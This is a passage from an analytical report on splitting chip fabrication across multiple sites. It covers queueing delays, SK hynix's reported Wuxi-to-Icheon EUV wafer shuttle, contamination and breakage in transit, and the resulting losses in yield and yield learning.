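The law holds for long-run averages, regardless of the order of the steps or how irregular the flow is. With separate lithography, the reference plant processes 333 wafers a day with a 105-day cycle time, so it has about 35,000 unfinished wafers (333 × 105), up from 25,000 on one site. The three-way split raises the total to 40,000.

In the first of those splits, an additional 10,000 wafers are in a crossing at any moment, which is a month's production and would fill 400 more carriers. Little's law also applies to each part of the crossing, so if driving takes two of the six hours, about 3,300 of those wafers are on the road at any moment.

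A government might accept the cost of those wafers and the month's delay. Slower yield learning would probably be a bigger problem, because engineers would wait longer to see the result of each change.

### Why late loads cost more than their own delay

The formula treats the hours per crossing as fixed, but the wait at the receiving site depends on how evenly the lots arrive. The machines can take each lot as it comes if one arrives every few minutes, but if 40 arrive together, most have to wait, and the machines may have been idle just before.

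The British mathematician John Kingman published a useful approximation for this in 1961. For a single machine,

average wait ≈ t × u / (1 − u) × (A + S) / 2,

where t is the average time the machine needs per lot and u is the share of the time it is busy. A and S measure how irregular the arrivals and the processing times are. They are zero for a perfectly regular flow, and A is one when lots arrive at random.

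Suppose a scanner takes 15 minutes per lot and is busy 90 percent of the time, so that u / (1 − u) is 9. If A and S are both 0.5, the average wait is 15 × 9 × 0.5, or about 68 minutes. If erratic deliveries raise A to 2, the average wait grows to 169 minutes. The extra 101 minutes is more than the hour allowed for queueing in the six-hour crossing, and each lot is delayed this way 60 times. If the scanner is busy 95 percent of the time, the extra wait is more than three and a half hours per visit, or about nine days over the whole route.

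Transport disruptions cause much longer delays when machines are busy. Suppose a blocked road stops all deliveries to the lithography site for two hours, and the site has no other lots to work on. When the road clears, two hours' worth of lots arrive at once while the normal flow continues. Machines that are normally busy 90 percent of the time have spare capacity equal to a ninth of that flow, so they need 2 × 9 = 18 hours to catch up. About 600 more lots arrive during those 18 hours and wait behind the backlog. If the machines are normally busy 95 percent of the time, catching up takes 38 hours.

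Re-entrant flow then spreads the delay, because the late lots go back to the other site in a bunch, queue there and return for their next layer still off schedule. If each lot moves between the sites only once, late lots don't return to disrupt the first site again.

The owner could keep a stock of waiting lots at the lithography site so that the scanners always have work, but an hour's stock would make every lot wait an hour longer on each of its 60 visits, adding two and a half days to the cycle time. Spare scanners would also help. If the scanners were busy only 70 percent of the time, the site would recover from the blocked road in under five hours, but it would need nearly 30 percent more of them. Commercial fabs avoid idle machines because they are so expensive, and SK hynix's prospectus describes fabs running at full utilisation, 24 hours a day. The owner of a secret fab might not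 care about the expense, but scanners are also the machines that would be hardest to get.

So 30 days is probably an underestimate when lithography is done at a separate site, unless the sites are close together or have a lot of spare equipment. Irregular arrivals hardly matter when wafers move between sites only once or twice.

### SK hynix and the wafers that went to Korea

The best commercial evidence comes from SK hynix, which has reportedly been sending part-finished wafers from China to South Korea for EUV exposure. In 2021 its plant in Wuxi, near Shanghai, produced about half of the company's DRAM, the working memory of computers, and 15 percent of the world's, according to the Taipei Times (2021). SK hynix planned to install EUV machines there, but the United States objected to such advanced tools going to China. Bits&Chips' *SK Hynix barred from installing ASML’s EUV scanners in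 Chinese fab* reports that the company's chief executive had raised the matter with officials in Washington.

SK hynix discussed a way around the problem in an October 2022 earnings call. Moon (2022), in *SK Hynix "Cut Investment by 50% Next Year"*, reported that expanding the Wuxi plant without EUV there would mean keeping some EUV machines in Korea to support it and accepting higher production costs. Moon's shorter report of the call, *SK Hynix "If next year's China export control license is not extended"*, says the company was "considering backing up some EUV equipment in Korea". This possible plan seems to be the closest SK hynix has come to acknowledging a shuttle.

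The more specific account appeared in the Seoul Economic Daily, a Korean newspaper, in January 2024. According to TrendForce's *Increasing HBM Capacity to Sustain Market Share, SK Hynix Rumored to Upgrade* (2024), which relayed the report, Wuxi would carry out part of the process for 1a, a newer generation of DRAM. The wafers would then travel about 900 km to the company's plant at Icheon in Korea for EUV exposure and return to Wuxi for the remaining steps. SK hynix replied that it could not confirm its plans for the factory. Later that month its chief financial officer confirmed that Wuxi would move to 1a, according to the Korea Herald's *SK hynix posts surprise Q4 profit, signaling chip recovery* (2024), but the article does not mention where the EUV work would happen.

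Two years later the shuttle was apparently running. In January 2026 the Korean trade paper ETNews reported that the upgrade was complete, with the EUV steps done in Korea and the rest in Wuxi, according to an English version that a SemiWiki member reposted. The article put Wuxi's capacity at 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month, with about 90 percent on the 1a process. If all the 1a wafers go to Korea for the EUV steps, more than 160,000 make the trip each month.

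ETNews attributes its account to the industry, not to SK hynix. SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026) gives the same output figures without mentioning EUV, and the manufacturing section of the prospectus lists the fabs in both countries but does not mention wafers moving between them. The output figures alone would not prove that the shuttle ran, because the American company Micron made its DRAM of the same generation without EUV. SK hynix has not confirmed the shuttle, but it probably did run, because a detailed plan from 2024 matches a separate description from 2026 and the company's 1a chips use EUV.

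### One EUV layer or two

The number of crossings depends on how many layers need EUV. DiskMFR's *Tech Giants’ New Tactic*, a memory vendor's blog post relaying the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, reports one such layer and says this is why SK hynix finds the extra cost acceptable. TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*, which draws on ZDNet Korea, also reports one for this generation.

Physical evidence seems to show that SK Hynix's 1a memory process uses EUV at two levels. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found EUV patterning in a 1a chip at the first metal layer and at the small pads under the memory cells' capacitors (*SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics*). The firm's *SK hynix H5CGD8MHBD-X021 D1a EUV 24Gb DDR5 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* covers a larger chip from the same process and also lists EUV at the first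 metal layer.

These accounts may not conflict, because one mask can pattern different structures in different parts of a chip. In an earlier Samsung memory chip, a single EUV mask formed both the capacitor pads in the memory array and another set of pads in the circuits beside it, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *Inside Samsung's D1z LPDDR5 DRAM with EUVL*. SK hynix's two levels could likewise come from one exposure, but nobody seems to have shown that they do.

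A lot that needs one exposure at Icheon makes two crossings, one each way. A lot that needs two separate exposures makes four, or two if Icheon also carries out the steps between them. The plausible range is therefore two to four crossings per lot.

### The fire of 2013

SK hynix reportedly did something similar after a 2013 fire at its Wuxi plant destroyed some production lines and halved capacity to 65,000 wafers a month. According to DiskMFR, the company flew part-finished wafers to Icheon for the steps Wuxi could no longer perform, then flew them back to China to be completed. Production recovered in two and a half months, compared with the six months to a year the industry had expected. TrendForce also mentions the episode as a precedent for the EUV plan.

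Both accounts date from about a decade after the fire, and neither gives the number of wafers, the number of trips or the share of chips that worked. Repairs at Wuxi must have contributed to the recovery. Still, the episode suggests that a chipmaker can improvise a few crossings in an emergency, at least with the less demanding processes of 2013.

### How far the SK hynix case reaches

If the EUV shuttle's 160,000 wafers a month travel in lots of 25, they make about 13,000 crossings, not far below the 16,000 that the reference plant would need to keep its EUV layers on a separate site. A rich company operating in the open can therefore manage a large total number of crossings.

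But SK hynix reaches that total with a huge number of wafers that each make only two to four trips. The company has not published how long a crossing takes, but even three days from door to door would add only six days to the cycle time for one exposure, or twelve days for two separate exposures. A process with separate lithography would require 120 trips per wafer, so the same three days would add 360 days, and a wafer would take well over a year to finish. A state could avoid most of that delay by putting its sites an hour or two apart, but each wafer would still have to survive all 120 trips.

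The company can also choose when a wafer travels. Because it exposes only one or two layers in Korea, its engineers can prepare the wafer's surface for the journey and plan the steps before and after to suit the trip. The sites at both ends are complete fabs with their own cleaning and measuring tools and experienced staff. A dispersed fab would have to ship wafers at every layer, including those where waiting does the most harm.

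It is unclear whether SK hynix would accept more crossings. Its next generation, 1b, has four EUV layers according to TweakTown, which could mean up to eight crossings per lot, and the generation after that has at least five. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025), citing the Korean newspaper Hankyung, reports that the company is keeping both generations in Korea. The number of crossings may be the reason, but the article also describes a US policy against exporting equipment for upgrades to Chinese plants, which could be enough on its own to keep the newer processes out of Wuxi.

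## Contamination and damage between sites

When a wafer leaves a fab partway through production, it leaves the filtered air and automatic handling that keep it clean. SK hynix's wafers probably leave two to four times. If lithography were done at a separate site, every wafer would leave 120 times, so even slight harm on each trip could add up to a large loss.

### Sealed carriers and overhead tracks

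Each lot sits in a sealed carrier called a front-opening unified pod, or FOUP, which holds the wafers one above another on plastic ribs. Each machine opens the pod's door into a small chamber of filtered air, where a robot arm takes out the wafers, so the wafers are almost never exposed to the open room.

According to Zängle, Pfeffer and colleagues in *Experimental Wafer Carrier Contamination Analysis and Monitoring*, a lot spends around 80 percent of its production time in storage and transport. At the reference plant that would be 60 of the 75 days, or about a day per mask layer. Because wafers spend so long in their pods, many fabs flush the pods with nitrogen in the storage racks or at the loading ports to drive out moisture and reactive vapours. A truck would need its own nitrogen supply to keep flushing the pods.

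### Boxes for the road

SEMI, the trade association that publishes equipment standards for the chip industry, specified the standard shipping box for 300 mm wafers to carry blank wafers from the silicon maker to the fab. SEMI does not intend the box for use during chip production, and recommends that a machine move the wafers into another carrier when they arrive.

SEMI also has a specification for a box that carries wafers between chip factories. To make transport cheaper, the box fits 25 wafers into about the space of a 13-wafer pod. But SEMI specified only the physical interfaces and set no limits on contamination, so a compliant box could still be dirty. Both standards are now inactive, but this is weak evidence of low demand, since silicon makers still ship blank wafers in boxes of the first kind.

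If the wafers travel in a special box, a robot arm has to move them into it at one site and out of it at the other. With separate lithography, that adds 240 transfers per wafer, and the arm can scratch a wafer or shed particles during any of them. The owner could instead leave the wafers in their ordinary pods and put the pods in padded cases, as assumed for the six-hour crossing. The outside of each pod would then need careful cleaning before the pod went back on the ceiling track.

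### Vapours inside the carrier

A sealed pod also traps whatever the wafers give off. After etching with a fluorine-based plasma, some fluorine stays behind in porous films and bits of resist. It reacts with moisture to form hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive gas that the pod's plastic can absorb and later release onto other wafers. Zängle and colleagues measured the gas in about 100 pods at a plant in Dresden owned by Infineon, a German chipmaker, and found the highest levels after this kind of etching. They include a microscope image of the kind of corrosion such vapours can cause in aluminium wiring.

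Very little vapour is enough. *Identification and quantification of FOUP molecular contaminants inducing defects* links crystals growing on wafers, and corrosion, to hydrogen fluoride and two organic acids at levels between a few and a few tens of parts per billion. Pfeiffer Vacuum's *From surface molecular contamination (SMC) to defects*, part of a handbook from a company that sells pod analysers, gives the dose a wafer receives as

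dose = concentration × exposure time.

At a steady 10 parts per billion, five minutes on a ceiling track gives a dose of 0.8 ppb-hours, while a six-hour trip between sites gives 60. The difference is smaller over a whole route, because wafers at the reference plant already spend about 60 days in pods and separate lithography would add up to 30 more. But a fab on one site can schedule most of the waiting after steps that leave a stable surface, and keep within its queue-time limits after the others. A dispersed fab would have a six-hour wait at every trip, whatever step came before it.

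There is also good evidence that a well-run plant can control these vapours. Franze, Schneider and Kaskel, in *Wafer Container Monitoring Concerning Airborne Molecular Contaminations*, analysed more than 150 pods at the same Infineon plant and found no levels high enough to harm yield. Zängle and colleagues found that hydrogen fluoride levels depended much more on the last process step and had no link to how many times a pod's door had opened since its last cleaning. Repeated opening may therefore not be a serious problem for this gas. But Infineon's plant makes power chips, which have much coarser features than AI processors, and its pods stayed inside the building.

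A wafer can pick up particles in transit even if nobody opens the shipping box, because the box itself can give off vapours. Okazaki, Niehoff and colleagues (2010), in *VOC induced particle generation during wafer transportation and its solution*, traced particles on 300 mm wafers to organic vapours in the box during shipping.

### Shaking and shock

Vibration makes a wafer rub against the ribs that hold it, which sheds particles of plastic and silicon. If a particle lands on a wafer before etching, it can shield the film underneath and leave a bridge between two wires. It can also stop a wire or a contact from forming.

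In *Eigenfrequenzbestimmung von Wafern* ("Determining the Natural Frequencies of Wafers"), Müller, Schmidt and colleagues hung a pod from a vibrating test rig the way a ceiling vehicle would hold it. A processed wafer shook hardest between 41 and 50 vibrations a second. They could hear it rattling, which suggests it was lifting off the pod's ribs. In the same range, an empty pod amplified the rig's movement up to tenfold, from an acceleration of 2.5 m/s² to about 25 m/s².

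Those accelerations are far below the 350 m/s² that broke wafers in earlier tests, so ordinary vibration is more likely to create particles than to break wafers. However, if a worker drops a case half a metre and it stops within a centimetre, the average deceleration is about 490 m/s². Padding would reduce that, but Müller and colleagues warn that if the top wafer in a pod breaks, its splinters can destroy all the others.

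Particles from vibration are a practical problem when blank wafers are shipped. *Wafer Packing Box for Vibration Suppression Material Optimization* reports many complaints from wafer buyers about surface defects and foreign material caused by shaking in transit, and finds that a better packing material can reduce the vibration substantially.

Transport is probably not the main source of particles in a fab, though. *Parametric Operator Inference to Simulate the Purging Process in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) describes particles from the production processes as the most unavoidable and high-risk kind. A dispersed fab would have all of those particles, plus the ones from 120 trips.

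### Cold and damp air

In cleanroom air at 21°C and 45 percent humidity, water condenses on anything colder than about 9°C. If a pod cooled below that on a winter road and a worker opened it before it warmed up, water could condense on the wafers. Water speeds up the corrosion of bare metal and helps leftover fluorine turn into hydrogen fluoride.

A pod that isn't airtight also takes in outside air as it cools. Gas that cools by 20°C shrinks by about 7 percent, and air from the truck flows in. The effect is larger on a flight, because the pressure in a cargo hold can drop by about a quarter during the climb and recover during the descent. Filters stop particles in that air but not moisture, which can change line widths in some metal-oxide resists.

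Heated trucks, airtight cases and time to warm up would deal with most of this, but each extra hour per crossing adds five days to the cycle time.

### Copper in the wrong place

Wafers can also carry contamination from one site's machines to another's. Copper is the biggest concern. It moves through silicon faster than comparable metals, even at room temperature, according to the trade magazine R&D World, and it weakens the thin insulating film in a transistor's gate. *The Strong Degradation of 30 Å Gate Oxide Integrity Contaminated by Copper* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2001) reports much higher leakage and earlier breakdown in 3 nm films at a contamination of only 10 parts per billion.

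Copper spreads from wafer to wafer by contact. The plating machine leaves some on the wafer's rim and sometimes on its back, where a robot arm can pick it up and pass it to the next wafer. Around 2000, the industry aimed to keep copper on wafers for the newest chips to at most 1.3 × 10¹⁰ atoms per square centimetre, or roughly one copper atom for every 50,000 silicon atoms at the surface. In *Addressing Cu contamination via spin-etch cleaning*, Lysaght and West describe how Sematech, an American research consortium, used to keep to such limits on shared machines by running copper wafers through lithography only on "copper Fridays" and then decontaminating the equipment.

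In Semiconductor Digest's *Contamination concerns dull copper's benefits*, a Sematech manager calls copper in the front end a "killer" defect, and the article warns that a fab may not detect it until the wafers are finished. By then the copper may have affected every wafer on the line, which at the reference plant would be up to 25,000.

Some experiments found copper less dangerous. Gu, Duong and colleagues, in *Impact of Wafer Backside Cu Contamination to 0.18 um node Devices*, put up to 10¹⁶ copper atoms per square centimetre on the backs of finished wafers, close to a million times the target, and heated them for seven hours. The transistors suffered no significant harm, but their gates were already formed and the temperature never went above 450°C. Wafers contaminated before their gates are formed still have to go through much hotter steps. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2004), in *The Copper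 Contamination Effect of Al2O3 Gate Dielectric on Si*, found that a gate film of aluminium oxide resisted copper much better than one of silicon dioxide. Advanced chips now use gate films based on hafnium oxide, so the results from 2001 may overstate the danger, though none of these experiments tested a current transistor.

The risk of copper contamination depends on where the owner divides the process. If one site makes the transistors and another makes the wiring, wafers travel only from the first to the second, so the owner mainly has to check for copper on the empty pods that come back. A separate lithography site would receive both wafers with unfinished transistors and wafers with copper wiring. It would need two sets of scanners, or very reliable cleaning before any copper wafer reached a shared one. Ordinary fabs have the same problem, but they don't have to send both kinds of wafer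 through the same trucks and unpacking rooms.

Franze and colleagues found a gas containing boron in some pods, mostly after ion implantation and etching. Fabs add boron to silicon to control how it conducts, so stray boron can change a transistor's behaviour. Infineon uses different types of pod for different parts of the route to stop boron and metals from spreading.

### Checks on wafers from outside

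One dirty wafer can contaminate a machine, so sites are careful about accepting wafers from elsewhere. The MEMS and Nanotechnology Exchange was an American network that arranged for customers' wafers to be processed at several research and commercial sites. It let each site refuse any job the site thought might contaminate or damage its equipment, and the network's agreement made every site responsible for protecting itself.

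Optical inspection tools can detect particles but not a few billion metal atoms, which laboratories look for in two main ways. They can shine X-rays across the wafer at a shallow angle and identify each metal from the X-rays it gives off. They can also dissolve the top of the surface with acid vapour, collect the metals in a droplet, and count them with a mass spectrometer. Fraunhofer IPMS's *Advanced analytical expertise for ensuring the quality of wafer surfaces* shows a droplet scanning both the face of a rotating wafer and its edge.

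These checks are awkward to do on wafers that a fab wants to sell. Dissolving the surface damages it, and Lysaght and West point out that X-raying the back means laying the wafer face down. A site can instead send a blank test wafer with each load. The reference plant with separate lithography would need 40 of these tests a day if each vehicle carried 40 lots. A test wafer also shows only what happened to it, not what is on the edge of every other wafer in the load.

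Cleaning is the other safeguard. Lysaght and West spun wafers face down on a cushion of nitrogen while acid removed copper from the back and the rim. The process regularly left fewer than 5 × 10¹⁰ copper atoms per square centimetre. This is a large improvement but can still be several times the target. The process worked best when a film had kept the copper out of the silicon, because otherwise the acid also had to remove some silicon.

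European research institutes have recently shown that sites can agree on such checks. Wandesleben, Truffier-Boutry and colleagues compared the metal tests used at CEA-Leti in France, imec in Belgium and Fraunhofer in Germany, and found that all three could detect similarly small amounts of metal. In 2026 Fraunhofer IPMS and CEA-Leti announced their first exchange of 300 mm wafers for experimental memory devices, with metal tests throughout. The wafers went through short sequences of steps to test materials, which is far from making a complete processor. A state that owned all its sites could set common rules more easily than separate institutes can. It could even order every site to accept every lot, but then a single contaminated machine could spread copper to all of them.

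### What each crossing does to yield

Damage in transit reduces output in two ways. Some wafers break or become too dirty to use, which lowers line yield, the share of wafers that reach the end of production. On the wafers that survive, fewer of the chips work. ITRS's *Yield Enhancement* (2005), a chapter of the industry's former technology roadmap, covers this second kind of loss.

Losing whole wafers would probably be a smaller problem than small defects, which are more likely to hit a large chip because it has more area. If one wafer in 10,000 broke on each crossing between sites, 120 crossings would destroy about 1.2 percent of the wafers.

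The simplest way to estimate their effect is the Poisson yield formula:

Y = exp(−A × D),

where Y is the share of chips that work, A is the area of a chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A × D is the average number of fatal defects per chip. If defects land at random, exp(−A × D) is the chance that a particular chip has none.

If each crossing between sites adds 0.001 fatal defects per square centimetre, a 300 mm wafer, with an area of about 707 square centimetres, gains less than one fatal defect per crossing. For an AI chip of 8 square centimetres, about the size of an H100, one crossing multiplies yield by exp(−0.008), or 0.992, which an owner would hardly notice. After 120 crossings the factor is exp(−0.96), or 0.38, so a process that would yield 70 percent on one site would yield about 27 percent.

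The table gives the factor for different cuts and chip sizes at the same assumed defect rate:

| Crossings per lot | 1 cm² chip | 4 cm² chip | 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (between transistors and wiring) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| 2 (one layer sent out and back) | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| 40 (only the EUV layers) | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 120 (all lithography) | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 180 (lithography, etch and deposition) | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

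Smaller chips reduce the loss considerably. An owner could make a processor from eight chips of 1 square centimetre and join them in the package. With separate lithography, 89 percent of the small chips would escape damage in transit, compared with 38 percent of the large ones. But this helps only if the owner tests the small chips before joining them. Without testing, all eight chips in a processor would have to escape damage by chance, and the probability of that is also about 38 percent. Dividing the processor also makes packaging harder and slows the signals between its parts.

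The 0.001 figure is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. With a tenth as many defects per crossing, 120 crossings would multiply the yield of the large chip by 0.91, a loss many governments would accept. With ten times as many, fewer than one chip in 10,000 would work. To keep the loss to 10 percent, each crossing could cause no more than about one fatal defect for every 13 wafers. None of the studies of pods and shipping boxes described here measured fatal defects per trip, so it is hard to know whether a careful operator could manage that.

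The formula also somewhat overstates the losses, because real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched. With a common correction for moderate clustering, the factor after 120 crossings is about 0.46 instead of 0.38. Spare circuits would also save some damaged chips. Even so, at a factor of 0.46 the owner would have to start more than twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips, and would need more than twice as many machines and trips.

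### Wafers that already travel

Chip companies ship wafers around the world every day, mostly without trouble, because those wafers are covered differently in transit from wafers moved between split production sites.

A blank wafer has nothing on it to damage, and the fab can clean it thoroughly when it arrives. A finished wafer on its way to a packaging plant has a tough outer layer, usually silicon nitride or oxide and often a polymer as well. Only the metal contacts are exposed, and they are thousands of times wider than a transistor's smallest features. Entegris' *Beginning-to-End Wafer Handling Solutions* (2018), a brochure from a maker of wafer carriers, shows separate containers for blank wafers entering a fab and for wafers leaving it.

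Partly finished wafers are also shipped between sites, but engineers choose the stage at which this happens. In split manufacturing, the first foundry can cover its last metal layer with an insulating film before shipping. The second foundry can then clean the film before opening any contacts.

*AMD, Partners Produce Test Chip Using EUV Lithography* (2008) describes an experiment in which the American chipmaker AMD made transistors on test wafers in Dresden and sent them to Albany, New York, where an early EUV scanner patterned the first layer of metal wiring. After more processing, AMD tested the transistors and found them very similar to those on wafers made without EUV. So unfinished wafers can survive a flight across the Atlantic at one of the more delicate points in the process. But AMD did this for only one layer of a test chip and did not report how many chips worked.

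A fab with separate lithography couldn't choose when to move its wafers in this way. Half of its 120 trips would carry wafers to the scanner covered by a newly deposited film. Those trips are fairly safe, because the lithography site could wash off most particles before coating the wafer with resist. The other 60 would carry wafers back with a developed resist pattern, whose lines can be only tens of nanometres wide. Scrubbing would knock the lines over, and strong cleaning chemicals would dissolve them. A particle that fell into an opening in the pattern on the way would probably still be there when the etch began. If inspectors at the etch site noticed it, they could strip the resist and send the wafer back for another exposure, which would add two trips.

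If etch and deposition were also at separate sites, another 60 trips would carry wafers with freshly etched trenches and holes. Particles are hard to wash out of such narrow gaps, and the bare surfaces inside them react with moisture and leftover etch gases. The owner could cover the wafer with a temporary film for each trip, but the etch site would then need deposition machines, and the next site would have to remove the film without damaging what was underneath. Applying and removing the film could also introduce new defects each time.

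## How dispersal slows the improvement of yield

A split fab could produce few working chips even if no wafers were damaged in transit, because a new process usually starts with a low yield even in a single building. Engineers then spend months or years finding the steps that cause the failures. Splitting the fab slows that search and makes some causes much harder to tell apart.

### Finding the bad step

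*Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis* (Idé and Miyaguchi, 2025) notes that the latest processes have more than a thousand steps. A chip that fails its final test could have gone wrong at any of them. Fabs usually measure only a sample of wafers along the way, because checking every wafer at every step would take too long.

When some lots come out worse than others, engineers look for a machine that the bad lots went through more often than the good ones. They can then run an experiment to test whether that machine is the cause. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) describes the usual design, in which engineers split a lot in half just before the step in question, treat the halves differently, and recombine them for the rest of the route. The halves share everything else, so any difference in their average yield comes from the change or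 from random noise.

The noise can be large. Bohn took wafer-by-wafer yields from five plants and simulated the same experiment at each. At all but one of them, engineers would have missed a 3 percent yield improvement more than a fifth of the time, and most improvements after a process's first year were no bigger than that. These were plants of the early 1990s, with far simpler chips, but the statistics are the same today. The typical error in comparing the two halves is

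s × √(2 / n),

where s is the spread in yield from wafer to wafer and n is the number of wafers in each half. If s is 5 percentage points and n is 12, the error is about 2 points, so a real gain of 3 points is hard to distinguish from luck.

Transport would make this worse if it damaged wafers in the same lot unevenly. If it added an independent spread of 5 points, s would rise to about 7, because the squares of independent spreads add, and engineers would need twice as many wafers to get the same precision. Damage that hit the whole lot equally would matter less, because it would affect both halves.

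### Correcting one step with another

Fabs also correct small errors before they become defects. If a film comes out 2 percent too thick, the etcher can run slightly longer on that lot. A fab split across several sites could still do this, since the measurement can be sent over a network well before the truck delivers the wafer. The main risk is that the wafer's surface changes on the way, making the measurement out of date.

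Corrections in the other direction are harder. When etched lines turn out too wide, engineers adjust the scanner for the lots that follow. A simple rule is

new correction = old correction + k × latest error,

where k is between 0 and 1 so that the scanner doesn't overreact to every random variation. The error has to exist before anyone can measure it, and with a separate lithography site that means waiting for the wafer to reach the etcher. A scanner that takes 15 minutes per lot and is busy 90 percent of the time exposes about 22 lots, or 540 wafers, during a six-hour crossing. The lithography site can catch any error that is visible in the resist, but some problems appear only after the etch. A fab on one site can rush a single lot to the etcher and hold the others until it has the result.

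Layers also line up best when the same scanner prints them. If the alignment error is 2 nm on the same scanner and switching to a different one adds an independent 2 nm error, the total is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 nm, on layers that can tolerate only a few nanometres.

A separate lithography site could still match its scanners to one another, since they would all be in one building. But if a truck brought several lots that needed the same scanner, the lots would have to queue for it while other scanners stood idle. The engineers would also need records from the deposition site, because films bend and stretch the wafer, which affects alignment.

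### One defect hunt, on one site and on three

Suppose engineers at a fab on one site find broken wires at the same metal layer in 10 of the last 40 lots. They look up every machine those lots visited and find that one etch chamber processed 12 of the 40 lots, including 9 of the 10 bad ones. If the chamber had nothing to do with the problem, the chance of an overlap that strong would be less than 1 in 100,000. Even if the engineers checked a thousand combinations of machine and step, they would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding such a coincidence.

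They take the chamber out of production and split a lot between it and a good one. By evening they find particles only on wafers from the suspect chamber. They open it, find a part with a flaking coating, replace it and run test wafers. The chamber is back in use on the third day. The tenth bad lot must have had some other cause, which they may never find.

Now suppose the fab has separate sites for deposition, lithography and etch, and the same coating starts to flake. The 12 lots that went through that etch chamber all came off one truck, which was unloaded when the chamber happened to be free. Those lots shared a vehicle, an unpacking room and an etch chamber, so the engineers can't tell from the records alone which of the three shed the particles. They have to wait for more deliveries and spread each one across several chambers.

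It would help to know whether the wafers were clean when they left the lithography site. But if each site inspects a quarter of its lots, chosen independently, only one lot in 16 is inspected at both ends of the trip, and there is about an even chance that none of the 10 bad lots is among them. The sites could agree to inspect the same lots, but each would need its own inspection machines, and the engineers would have to make sure that both sets of machines counted particles the same way.

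Both the truck and the chamber might be shedding particles. Cleaning the chamber would then reduce the defects without ending them, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that they had fixed the wrong thing. They couldn't compare wafers that travelled with wafers that didn't, because a fab with separate lithography can't finish a wafer without moving it. They could send half a lot on an extra round trip and see how much worse it got, but this would take more time and damage more wafers.

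Each repeat of an experiment that runs from deposition through lithography to etch would also take 12 hours longer, because it includes two crossings between sites. The three-day search might then take a week or two. That delay would be tolerable for a single problem, but a new process has a great many of them. A fab divided only between transistors and wiring would avoid most of the delay, since each site would have its own scanners, etchers and deposition chambers and could diagnose most problems locally.

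### Fewer cycles in a year

Some faults, such as transistors that leak current, may not show until the chip is finished, so an experiment on one of them can take a full production cycle. The reference plant completes about 4.9 cycles a year at 75 days per cycle. Doing lithography at a separate site would lengthen each cycle to 105 days, reducing the number to 3.5 a year.

A simple model gives an idea of what the lost cycles cost. Suppose that engineers remove a fixed share f of the remaining defects in each cycle. After n cycles, the defect density is

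D = D₀ × (1 − f)ⁿ,

where D₀ is the density at the start. The table assumes that D₀ is 0.5 fatal defects per square centimetre and that f is 20 percent. It applies the Poisson yield formula to a chip of 8 square centimetres and leaves out any damage in transit.

| Layout | Cycle time in days | Cycles per year | Yield after one year | Yield after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 75 | 4.9 | 26% | 63% |
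| Transistors and wiring apart | 75.3 | 4.8 | 26% | 63% |
| All lithography on its own site | 105 | 3.5 | 16% | 43% |
| Lithography, etch and deposition all apart | 120 | 3.0 | 13% | 36% |

If each cycle teaches the engineers the same amount, a fab with separate lithography needs 1.4 years to learn what a fab on one site learns in a year, regardless of the numbers assumed for yield. After two years in this example, it would get about a third fewer working chips from the same number of wafers, though that figure does depend on the assumed numbers.

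Engineers at real fabs run many experiments at once and often put test wafers through only the steps they want to study, so they can learn without waiting for a full cycle. This reduces the loss from dispersal for problems they can isolate. On the other hand, the model assumes that an experiment on a dispersed fab is as informative as one on a single site, which is optimistic if travel between sites adds noise.

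### Developing a process in one place and running it in another

Nobody seems to have published yield figures for a logic fab split across several sites. The nearest evidence comes from companies that develop a process at one factory and then run it at another. Most of this evidence dates from the 1990s, when chips had far fewer layers and their smallest features were at least ten times larger than today's.

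Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, studied how well fabs introduced new processes. Companies did better when development and production were close together and used the same equipment, and when the company had a factory dedicated to development. Hatch and Mowery argue that some of what engineers learn applies only where they learned it, so a company loses that knowledge when it moves the process. They also found that yields improved because of deliberate work by engineers, and that higher production volume alone didn't explain the gains. A government could therefore make up some lost time by assigning more engineers, if it had them. But Hatch and Mowery found that debugging a new process took engineers away from improving existing ones.

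In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, from the same research programme at Berkeley, Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) found that factories that started with many defects struggled to catch up, especially on the most advanced processes. In a simulation based on yields from eight memory-chip processes, the average chip cost $15 before yield losses, and a poor start could add almost $14. The differences shrank over time but hadn't disappeared after three years.

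They also studied two companies under invented names. "Supreme Technologies" finished developing a memory process about a year late. Its development fab was small and had only one each of several critical machines, so test lots moved slowly. It also had to send chips abroad for packaging before it could test their reliability, and the packaging plant gave these small batches low priority. The delay had causes other than distance, too. About 90 percent of the process steps were new, compared with a usual 50 to 55 percent, and within six months of the transfer, managers changed the receiving factory to one that used wafers of a different diameter.

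The other company, "Multiplex Electronics", aimed for yields at the receiving factory within 1 percent of those at the development site. Production staff spent six months to a year at the development site before the move. Each factory also ran part of the process on more than 200 test wafers to check that their steps matched. According to Appleyard and colleagues, written instructions weren't enough because they often covered a single step and left out the failed experiments behind it, which existed only in an engineer's notebook or memory.

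Intel had similar trouble when it moved a 1-micron process to three other factories. The first, which was brand new, roughly matched the original yield. The other two were already running different processes. They changed the new process and its equipment, kept their existing manufacturing methods, and took several months to catch up. In the next generation, matching the original yield took about a year. Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly, which required a new factory to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Engineers compared the gases, temperatures and power going into each machine at the two sites, the result of each step, the behaviour of test structures, and the finished chips. If something didn't match, they had to find the cause rather than hide the difference by adjusting another setting.

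With this method, two new factories matched the yield of the original from the start. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, engineers traced it within a week to a typing error in a machine's recipe, because so little else differed between the factories. This is Intel's own favourable account of its policy, and there was no control group, but the difference before and after the policy is large.

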